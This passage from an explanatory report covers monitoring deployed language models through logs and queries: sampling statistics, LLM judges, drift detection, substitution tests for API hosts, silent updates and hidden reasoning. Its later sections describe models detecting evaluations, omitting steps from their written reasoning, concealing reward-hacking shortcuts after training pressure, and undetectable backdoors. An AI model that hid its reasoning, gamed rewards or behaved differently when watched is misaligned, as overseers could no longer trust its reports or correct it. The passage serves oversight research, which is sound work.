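The calculation holds only if the reader catches every fault. If the reader catches 90% of them, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 0.11%, and if the reader catches half, it is 0.2%.

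It also assumes that the conversations are independent, and donated histories usually break that assumption. The 138,000 conversations that Karnam and her colleagues collected came from only 300 people. Some faults, such as encouraging a delusion, depend heavily on the person. If no donor's history contained such a case, the safest calculation would use 300 donors and put the share of affected users below about 1%. Even this estimate would apply only to people like the donors.

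A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 30 of the 3,000 chats concern a death in the family and none of those 30 contains an invented rule, the assistant could still be inventing rules in nearly 10% of such chats. An agency that worries about bereaved customers should pick out their chats and read many more of them.

When the monitor does find faults, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. Three invented rules in 100 chats give an estimate of 3%, with a 95% range from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Thirty in 1,000 give the same estimate, with a range from 2% to 4.3%.

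### Why most alarms can be false

Nobody can read a million chats, so the agency will probably have software flag the suspicious ones. Suppose one chat in 10,000 contains a serious fault, and the software catches 90% of faulty chats and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound chats | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
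| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flags are correct (90 of about 10,090). The software rarely misjudges a chat, but sound chats outnumber faulty ones so heavily that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. Its flags would be more reliable for a more common fault. If three chats in a hundred contained an invented refund rule, the software would raise 270 true flags and 97 false ones in 10,000 chats, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be correct.

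An employer that disciplined staff based on flags like those in the table would be wrong about 99 times in 100. The flags are still useful for finding cases, because they cut the number of chats to read from a million to about 10,000. At a minute each, a person could check those in about 170 hours. Running the flagged chats through a second program with the same error rates could leave 81 true flags and about 100 false ones. But this works only if the two programs make unrelated mistakes, and two language models may well misclassify the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

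The agency might hope to correct the count by arithmetic. If f is the share of chats flagged, s the share of faulty chats that the software catches and e the share of sound chats that it wrongly flags, the true rate is:

r = (f − e) / (s − e)

The formula works well for the common fault, giving (3.67% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 3%. It is nearly useless for the rare fault. If the software really flags 0.99% of sound chats and the agency assumes 1%, the true rate is twice what the formula gives. If it really flags 1.01%, putting that figure into the formula with the same number of flags would give a rate below zero. People would have to check nearly four million sound chats to measure e that precisely. For rare faults, the agency needs people to read the flagged chats and count those that really contain the fault.

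### How accurate models are as judges

The software that flags chats is now often another language model. In an early test of language models as judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human experts to choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

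Today's models are far stronger, so those percentages are weak evidence about a judge that a company would use in late 2026. The study also measured preferences between answers, which is a different task from spotting a breach of a refund policy. Agreement is a poor measure for rare faults. If one chat in 10,000 is faulty, a program that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human reader 99.99% of the time. A company choosing a judge should ask for the share of faults it catches and the share of chats without faults that it wrongly flags, both measured on chats like its own.

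Staff can estimate the share of false flags fairly easily by reading a random sample of flagged chats. Missed faults are much harder to find. In the example above, the software misses 10 faults among nearly 990,000 unflagged chats, and staff would have to read about 300,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. The agency could instead write 200 faulty chats itself and slip them into the judge's queue. If the judge catches 180, its catch rate is probably between 85% and 94% for faults of that kind. Real faults may be subtler than invented ones, so the judge is likely to catch a smaller share of them.

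Narrow questions also help, as they did for the small models that Alamdari and her co-authors tested. "Did the assistant state a refund deadline, and what was it?" is easier to answer reliably than "Was this a good reply?" Ordinary software can then compare the stated deadline with the agency's policy.

### Detecting a change

Suppose the assistant refused 5% of requests last month and the agency wants to know if the rate has risen to 7%. Two samples from an unchanged model will differ a little by chance. The agency therefore has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm, conventionally 5% of the time, and how often it wants to detect a real rise of this size, conventionally 80%. Statisticians call these the significance level and the power of the test. The number of transcripts it needs from each month is approximately:

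n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The bracket in the middle measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the change, so smaller changes take many more transcripts to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 transcripts per month, while detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about 31,000.

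Even a clear rise in the refusal rate doesn't establish that the model changed, because the mix of questions may have changed instead. Suppose the model refuses 3% of ordinary booking questions and 23% of questions about travelling with a medical condition. If medical questions make up a tenth of the traffic, the overall refusal rate is 5%. If an outbreak of illness abroad doubles their share to a fifth, the overall rate rises to 7%, although the rate for each kind of question is the same as before. The agency can guard against this by tracking the refusal rate for each kind of question separately. That won't catch every difference, since the medical questions themselves may have become harder.

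The agency's own actions can also mislead it. A new line in the system prompt or a broken search tool may cause more refusals. If the judge is a model on another company's servers, an unannounced update to the judge can make the count jump even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the agency has kept old transcripts, it can have the updated judge score last month's chats again and see whether last month's figure changes too.

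A monitor that tracks many measures will raise some false alarms by chance. With 20 unrelated measures, each tested at the 5% level every week, an average of one will appear to change each week even if nothing has happened.

Developers sometimes update models without announcing it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this makes a developer's published safety tests harder to connect with the model it now serves. Accidental changes can be just as hard to notice. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's replies worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

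### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023 many users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In the revised version, the researchers asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, which is close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

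In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, criticised the first version of the study because all 500 of its numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a list of primes, the March version would therefore score nearly full marks and the June version almost none, even if neither could tell primes from composites. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of a loss of ability. A model gets most of its abilities from its long initial training, whereas developers adjust its behaviour cheaply and often through fine-tuning.

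The revised study answered the objection about primes, and the March version still scored 84%, probably because the composite numbers were easier to identify. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so most had a small factor such as 2, 3 or 5, which a model can spot, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30. The March version could apparently do the easier task when it worked through the steps.

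By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out its steps, even though the prompt asked for them, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the two versions were much closer in accuracy, at 59.6% and 51.0%. So most of the fall seems to have come from a change in how the model responded to one instruction, and a different prompt might have restored the better answers.

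A monitor can use a log to show that a model now gives worse answers to the questions people ask, but rarely that the model has lost the ability to answer them, since that would require trying other prompts, which is active probing. A business whose software depends on the replies may not care about this distinction, because the software breaks either way.

### Testing which model answers

A customer may also want to know if the model behind an API is the one it pays for. A host can save money by serving a smaller model, or a quantised one, whose weights are stored with less precision. An ordinary log is weak evidence of a substitution, because either model could plausibly have produced any single reply. Researchers have therefore designed statistical tests to detect such substitutions.

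Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies to the same prompts. One comes from the service under test and the other from a trusted reference. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then calculates:

gap = (average similarity within the first collection) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

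If the same model wrote both collections, the gap should be close to zero. To check whether a gap is too large to be chance, the auditor can pool the two collections, split them at random many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large. In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and took about ten replies to each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that put a hidden statistical watermark in their text.

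They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test does not identify the cause, which could be quantisation, an error in the settings or a different model.

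A dishonest host can easily recognise repeated, unusual prompts. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid them by taking 100 prompts from real chats and requesting one reply to each. They also generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own computer, using an authentic copy of the model. They score every reply by how far down the authentic model's list of likely next tokens its own tokens fall, then find where the service's reply ranks among the local ones. If both models are the same, the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere from bottom to top. If the ranks cluster at one end, that suggests the service is using a different model.

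Zhu and colleagues measured a test's power to detect substituted replies on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over every possible share of substituted replies. Their test scored 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit quantisation and at most 0.13 against 8-bit quantisation, which is milder. It scored 0.86 to 0.90 when a host had secretly added a prompt that weakens the model's safeguards. They also found that Gao's test raised false alarms about one service whose replies lacked the space at the start. The test always flagged this service, but did so only 21% of the time after they put the space back.

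### Tracking a service against its own past

Both tests need a reference, which is a serious obstacle for a model like Claude whose weights are secret. An auditor can avoid the problem by testing only whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes in a model using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the few most likely tokens. Every hour, the auditor sends the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The log probabilities vary between requests, so the test averages them for each token and measures how much the averages change between two periods. In laboratory trials, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices,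 compared with $146 for Gao's test.

Researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints appeared to change. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes, and two hosts replied that they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Hosts can easily block the method, because it needs log probabilities from one-token outputs. The researchers also tested access through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many hosts, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach there returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests of those models impossible there.

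*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only text. The researchers look for prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to its minimum. Most prompts then produce the same first word every time, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of the words. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

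### How reliable the tests are

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods against hosts that might be trying to hide a substitution, with poor results. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell quantised models from the originals and were right about 50% of the time. Benchmarks barely helped, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard test of general knowledge and its quantised version scored 77.8%. Asking a model for its name failed because a system prompt can make it give another one. Gao's test did no better than chance when a host used a quantised model for only 20% of replies.

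Cai and colleagues considered log probabilities the strongest software evidence, but found that they varied with the hardware and software running the model. The abstract of a later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* goes further and calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", including those that use log probabilities. This conflicts with Chauvin's results less than it seems to, because Cai's group compared a service with a copy running elsewhere, so differences in equipment could look like differences in the model. Chauvin's group compared each service with its own recent past, which cancels out constant differences in equipment, although a host that replaces its equipment can still set off an alarm.

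Honest hosts also choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add different default system prompts, often without documenting any of it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *API-TAIL* that an audit should accept all these variations. When they recalibrated their versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests to accept them, neither test could use 200 requests to detect a host that replaced 10% of replies.

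One method measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model. It first finds the temperature at which the replies as a whole look typical, which accounts for most honest differences in settings, and then counts the replies that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints in no more than 7% of audits. But in long replies, it almost never detected when one version of the previous Qwen release replaced the current one. In most audits, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, so a flag isn't proof of cheating. These results come from the company that developed the method, and other groups have not yet tested it against determined evasion.

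Substitution is most plausible among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. Eleven failed a check that compares replies to specially written prompts with the replies known models give. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a low score shows only that the service does not match the official one, while a match with another known model suggests, but does not prove, which model is answering.

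| Test | Does the auditor send prompts? | What the replies are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Yes, each one several times | A trusted sample, or the same service at an earlier date |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Yes, but ordinary ones, once each | Replies from a local copy of the model |
| API-TAIL | Yes, but ordinary ones, once each | Probabilities from the claimed model's weights |
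| Log-probability tracking | Yes, the same one every hour | The same service at an earlier date |
| Border inputs | Yes, the same few each time | The same service at an earlier date |

All five tests used active probing when their designers ran them. The rank-based test and API-TAIL might also work on an existing log, because they need only one reply to each ordinary prompt. If the travel agency rented Llama from a host, it could download the weights and score last month's replies without sending any new prompts. It would need the full prompts, including its system prompt and any tool results. If the model wrote hidden reasoning before it answered, the agency would lack some of the text the answer depended on, and the scores could mislead it.

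The agency cannot download Claude's weights, but it could send the same prompts to Claude through Amazon and through Anthropic's own API and use Gao's test to compare the replies. A match would suggest that both companies serve the same model, though that model might differ from the one Anthropic served last month.

The most dependable solution Cai and colleagues found is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that lets outsiders verify what software and weights it is running. It reduced total output by less than 3% when a server was handling 64 requests at once. But the host has to install it and provide the proof, so a customer can't use it to check a host that refuses.

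### Real traffic compared with tests

Read-only monitoring has one clear advantage over probing, because it records the model doing its ordinary work. A host that recognises test prompts can send them to the genuine model and send everyone else's prompts to a cheaper one. The model may also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use.

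Real traffic reduces this problem, because the agency's customers' chats include misspellings, half-finished questions and family emergencies that a test designer might not think of. A model may still mistake a strange but genuine request for a test.

In November 2025 the Washington Post published *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations*, based on chats that users had made public through shared links. In these chats, ChatGPT began its replies with words such as "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with words such as "no" or "wrong". This measurement suits outsiders because software can count opening words without anyone having to judge the replies. The result suggests that ChatGPT often agreed with users in these chats, but it does not establish how often ChatGPT should have disagreed. The chats also may not be typical, because people may be more likely to share chats they enjoyed.

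The travel agency is in a better position to judge, because it knows its own refund policy. But customers rarely ask exactly the same question twice, so if the assistant gives one strange answer about a cancelled flight to Lisbon, the log won't show whether it would give that answer every time or once in a thousand. The agency would have to send the question again to find out.

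## What inputs and outputs cannot reveal

A model affects people only through its output, so a full record of one past conversation shows nearly everything that matters about that conversation. If the travel agency has the record of a chat, it knows what the assistant told the customer and which flight it booked. Deeper access to the model would not change those facts.

Customers of a hosted model see less than that, however. Alamdari and her co-authors wrote the model as a fixed rule, oₜ = M(hₜ), which turns the history of a conversation into a reply. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT is dealing with something closer to:

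oₜ = Mᵥ(hₜ, sₜ)

Here v is the version running at that moment, and sₜ is whatever the developer or host adds on its own servers, such as extra instructions, filters or search results. The customer can record hₜ and oₜ but usually can't confirm v or see all of sₜ. Even if the customer knew both, its log would cover only the inputs its users typed. The log may also contain text that seems to explain the model's behaviour but doesn't do so reliably.

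### Hidden reasoning

Leading models usually work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text could, for instance, show the travel agency whether an assistant that invented a refund rule had misread the policy or never looked for one. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended investing more in reading such text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although they expected some misbehaviour to go unnoticed.

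Customers rarely get the full text of a model's reasoning. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, says that the API does not show reasoning tokens but that OpenAI charges for them. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* understood that customers could request a summary instead. Anthropic's documentation says that replies from Claude 5 and later models omit the thinking text unless the customer opts in to a summary. A different model writes that summary, according to Anthropic's guide to extended thinking. The full reasoning comes back encrypted, so the customer can return it on the next turn but cannot read it. Google had a similar arrangement when Gemini 2.5 was current, according to a user's post on its developer forum, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*.

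Developers give several reasons for this. AWS's *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to Claude's reasoning, says that summaries prevent misuse. Full reasoning would also be valuable to anyone training a rival model by distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it mentioned competitive advantage. It also wanted the model's reasoning to remain useful for its own monitoring, so it did not want to train the model to make that reasoning polite or compliant, and it did not want to show users the raw text.

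These are decent reasons for hiding the reasoning from the public, but they apply less to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide for its open-weight model, makes a similar distinction. It advises against showing the raw text to end users but suggests that the text might help researchers who study how models work inside.

A customer can still estimate how much hidden reasoning there was, because the bill covers all of it. If the assistant used to use 900 tokens on a refund question and now uses 50, something has probably changed. The agency should check its own settings first, since OpenAI's current guide lets customers set a model's reasoning effort, with values that can range from "none" to "max". Summaries are harder to compare over time. AWS warns that the summarising model's instructions may change, so a new tone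 in the summaries may not reflect a change in the model that answered.

### Filters, routing and tools on the developer's side

The same refusal in the log could have different causes. Suppose the assistant refuses to tell a passenger whether she can bring an oxygen cylinder on board. The agency wrote the system prompt and can see that nothing in it forbids the subject. The model may have refused, a safety filter may have replaced its answer, or the service may have routed the question to a smaller model that handles medical subjects badly.

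Abraham and Bucknall distinguish changes to the model's weights from changes to the surrounding system. The second group includes new filters, hidden instructions, search components, routing rules and differences between a company's chatbot and its API. None of the developers they studied states in its API replies which route a request took. The same GPT-5 model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it, because Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

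Tools create a similar gap when they run on the developer's servers. If the agency's own software searches for flights, the agency can log every result. But if the model uses the developer's web search, the agency may get the answer and some links but not the full pages the model read. The agency then can't easily tell whether the model invented a baggage rule or copied it from an outdated page.

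### Is the served model the one in the safety report?

Developers publish safety reports, often called system cards or model cards, with test results for each new model. These results are useful to a customer only if the model the customer reaches is the one the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can confirm this for the nine developers mentioned earlier and seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

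They scored the developers on 29 questions about version names, change notices, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety reports, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. The maximum score was 37 points. The scores are based on more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents and ordinary API access.

The average was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

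| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name currently means | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9 |
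| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match an API reply to a safety report | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

The release notes mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both figures) document changes in how an existing version behaves. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed in ten documented releases, so a customer who logged only the name would have thought they were using one model throughout.

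Even when a developer publishes a lot, readers may be unable to match the published results to a specific version of the model. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them.

Anthropic came closest to passing. It uses fixed identifiers for recent models, and according to its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the model served under that name is the one it tested.

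Hosts add further uncertainty. Abraham and Bucknall asked whether each of seven hosts shows the underlying version, discloses technical details such as quantisation, uses identifiers that cannot be reassigned, and keeps records of old deployments. Six hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

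The totals depend on how the researchers weighted different practices, so a gap of two or three points means little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each one before accepting it. A low score is evidence of missing public information, not of misconduct, since a developer may track all of this carefully inside the company.

The travel agency may therefore be unable to tell why its findings disagree with a safety report. Suppose Anthropic reports that a model rarely invents facts, but the agency finds invented rules in three chats out of a hundred. Anthropic may have tested easier questions, or the agency's prompt may be causing the problem. The agency may also be using a different version of the model, and no public record would let it rule that out.

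### Other customers, and questions nobody has asked

The agency cannot learn what happens in other customers' chats from its own logs, even if they are complete. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million chats, an agency with 10,000 chats a month should expect to see it about once in eight years. A developer that handles 100 million chats a month should expect about a hundred cases a month. The developer can also notice when one person spreads a harmful project over many accounts, each of which looks innocent alone. Customers could pool their logs to see more of these cases, but they would then have to share their users' words.

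A log also contains only the questions asked so far. Three thousand clean transcripts put an upper limit on the fault rate for traffic like last month's. They are much less reassuring about the first week of an airline strike, when thousands of stranded passengers ask about rules that nobody had needed before. The agency can use active probing to test questions about strikes in advance, but only the questions it thinks of.

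Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by querying the model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the model receives a particular kind of input.

Their method relies on digital signatures, which websites use to prove their identity. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The trainer makes the model check each input for a message with a valid signature. If there is one, the model gives whatever answer the trainer chose. Otherwise it answers exactly as it would without the check. A tester therefore sees no difference unless she happens to forge a signature. At a common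 security level, someone making a billion guesses every second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of forging one.

The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist and that the tester has realistic computing power, lacks the secret key and can only query the model. The first assumption is unproven, although much of internet security depends on it. Goldwasser and her colleagues worked with classifiers, such as a program that decides whether to approve a loan. Their reasoning carries over to a chatbot fairly directly, because a host could run the same check in ordinary software before the text reaches the model.

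The theorem is not evidence that any developer has planted such a backdoor. It concerns finding one before it is used. If somebody used a backdoor through the travel agency's assistant, the log would contain both the input and the reply. The agency might dismiss the reply as an ordinary mistake. If it became suspicious, it could trigger the behaviour again by sending the same input to the same model, but it still could not construct a new input that worked.

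Goldwasser and her colleagues also described a defence that does not require finding the backdoor: adding random noise to each input before it reaches the model. For a chatbot, a rough equivalent would be rewording each customer's message. That might break a hidden signature, but the monitoring would no longer be read-only.

### Why the model acted

Suppose a customer asks for a flight on Friday and the assistant recommends one for €420 when the search had also found one for €310. The agency can rule out a broken search tool because its log includes the search results. But it can't tell whether the model chose that flight because the system prompt included the word "comfortable", because it tends to choose the first item on a list, or because training biased it toward that airline.

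Asking the model for its reasons only produces another output. A better method is to rerun the conversation with one thing changed, such as the order of the flights, and see whether the recommendation changes. Hidden reasoning complicates this kind of active probing. According to Anthropic's support pages, its API returns an error for some accounts if a customer changes the instructions or messages before an encrypted block of reasoning. The customer can drop the block and continue, but the model then answers without its earlier reasoning, so the second run differs from the first in two ways.

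For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers who could establish that a model had some ability but often couldn't explain why, because the developer had not disclosed enough about the model's design and training.

### When visible reasoning misleads

Full access to a model's reasoning would help only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. It may leave out an important step if it can solve the problem without writing anything. If it can control what it writes, it may also leave the step out on purpose or because somebody told it to.

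The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has been tracking both abilities. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 AISI warned that oversight might weaken, based on a study of 25 expert interviews. It introduced the study in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. In December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

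The Chinese news site iFeng (2026) reports that in the tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when somebody is monitoring them.

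These results are stronger evidence that models can leave things out than that they do. The first test used mathematics, and a model that can do long calculations without writing out the steps may not handle a long booking the same way. In the second test, researchers told the models what to omit, and AISI has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use.

OpenAI's researchers became less optimistic during 2026 about monitoring models through their written reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how training affects this control and the ability to reason without writing. Better initial training and some design changes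 made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers called the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

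The trend isn't uniform. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that in October Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the relevant test did not yet exist.

A developer can also make the reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in an analysis that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that penalized the model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

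Suppose a monitor had counted the shortcuts that the model admitted to. Out of 1,000 shortcuts at the start, it would have counted 888. If shortcuts then rose by 26% to 1,260, it would have counted about 801, a tenth fewer than before. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty made the model mention them less. The result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

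An outside monitor is in a worse position than Google was, because it usually has only a summary of the reasoning and doesn't know whether the developer ever penalised what the model wrote. It should treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one as weak evidence that there is no problem.

Much ordinary monitoring doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. If the assistant promises a customer 90 days for a refund and the policy allows 30, the promise is wrong regardless of the model's reasoning. Unreliable reasoning matters most when monitoring is meant to determine whether a model intended to deceive somebody, or to catch a harmful plan before the model acts on it.

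### Whether an audit can rely on queries alone

In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Without access to a model's internals, auditors struggle to understand how it will behave in situations they haven't tested, or to study its parts separately. They also can't use some of the most effective methods for finding failures, which use the model's internal numbers to guide the search. Casper and his colleagues also wanted auditors to be able to train the model further, since this can uncover abilities that ordinary prompts don't, and to have information about the developer's training data, methods and internal tests.

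In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compared audits that use only inputs and outputs to biology without a microscope, and said that current methods mostly amount to "asking a machine whether it is safe". That criticism is fair to some questionnaires, but not to a monitor that reads what an assistant did with real customers, because such a monitor doesn't rely on the assistant's assessment of itself. Tlaie and Farrell accepted that outside evaluators had found real risks using only inputs and outputs. Bucknall and Trager's interviews suggested in 2023 that sending prompts and collecting replies was enough for many evaluations of the time, though researchers expected to need more access for future models.

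How much access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to claim. One good transcript may be enough to show that a model does something harmful. The customer in the Air Canada case relied on a screenshot of what the chatbot had written, and nobody needed to examine how it worked. But if she wants to claim that a model will not do something harmful, she has to rule out harmful outputs for all the inputs she didn't try, and Casper and his colleagues are right that querying is a poor way to do this.

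Deeper access doesn't fully solve that problem either. For one simple type of network, Goldwasser and her colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. This result depends on a further assumption about a hard mathematical problem. Tlaie and Farrell suggest that evaluators can find backdoors by examining how a model's outputs respond to small changes. That may catch careless tampering, but it can't catch every backdoor if the assumption holds.

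Partial evidence becomes harmful when a company overstates it. A deployer that found no problems in a month of logs could call this an independent safety audit, and its customers might believe it. The remedy is to state what the monitor examined and for how long. Logs are still worth reading even though they can't prove a model safe.

### What would close the gaps

Developers could easily provide some of the missing information. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager asked them to keep versions stable and make clear which model a researcher is using. Three years later, only five of the nine developers in the *Silent Updates* study documented a snapshot that customers could choose and rely on. A fixed identifier lets a monitor compare this month's log with last month's if the developer also keeps filters and hidden instructions the same or announces changes to them.

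Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for such announcements. A large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require new safety tests. A smaller drift in its replies to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as a filter or routing rule would require public notice within a set time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. A company could keep its model's replies to the fixed prompts steady while other replies changed, so they suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some secret.

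An identifier is only a label that the company attaches to its replies. The host Replicate goes further by identifying each deployment with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that changes whenever they do. Abraham and Bucknall think this lets an evaluator confirm later that the deployment has not changed. A customer might object that the host itself reports the hash and could run something else.

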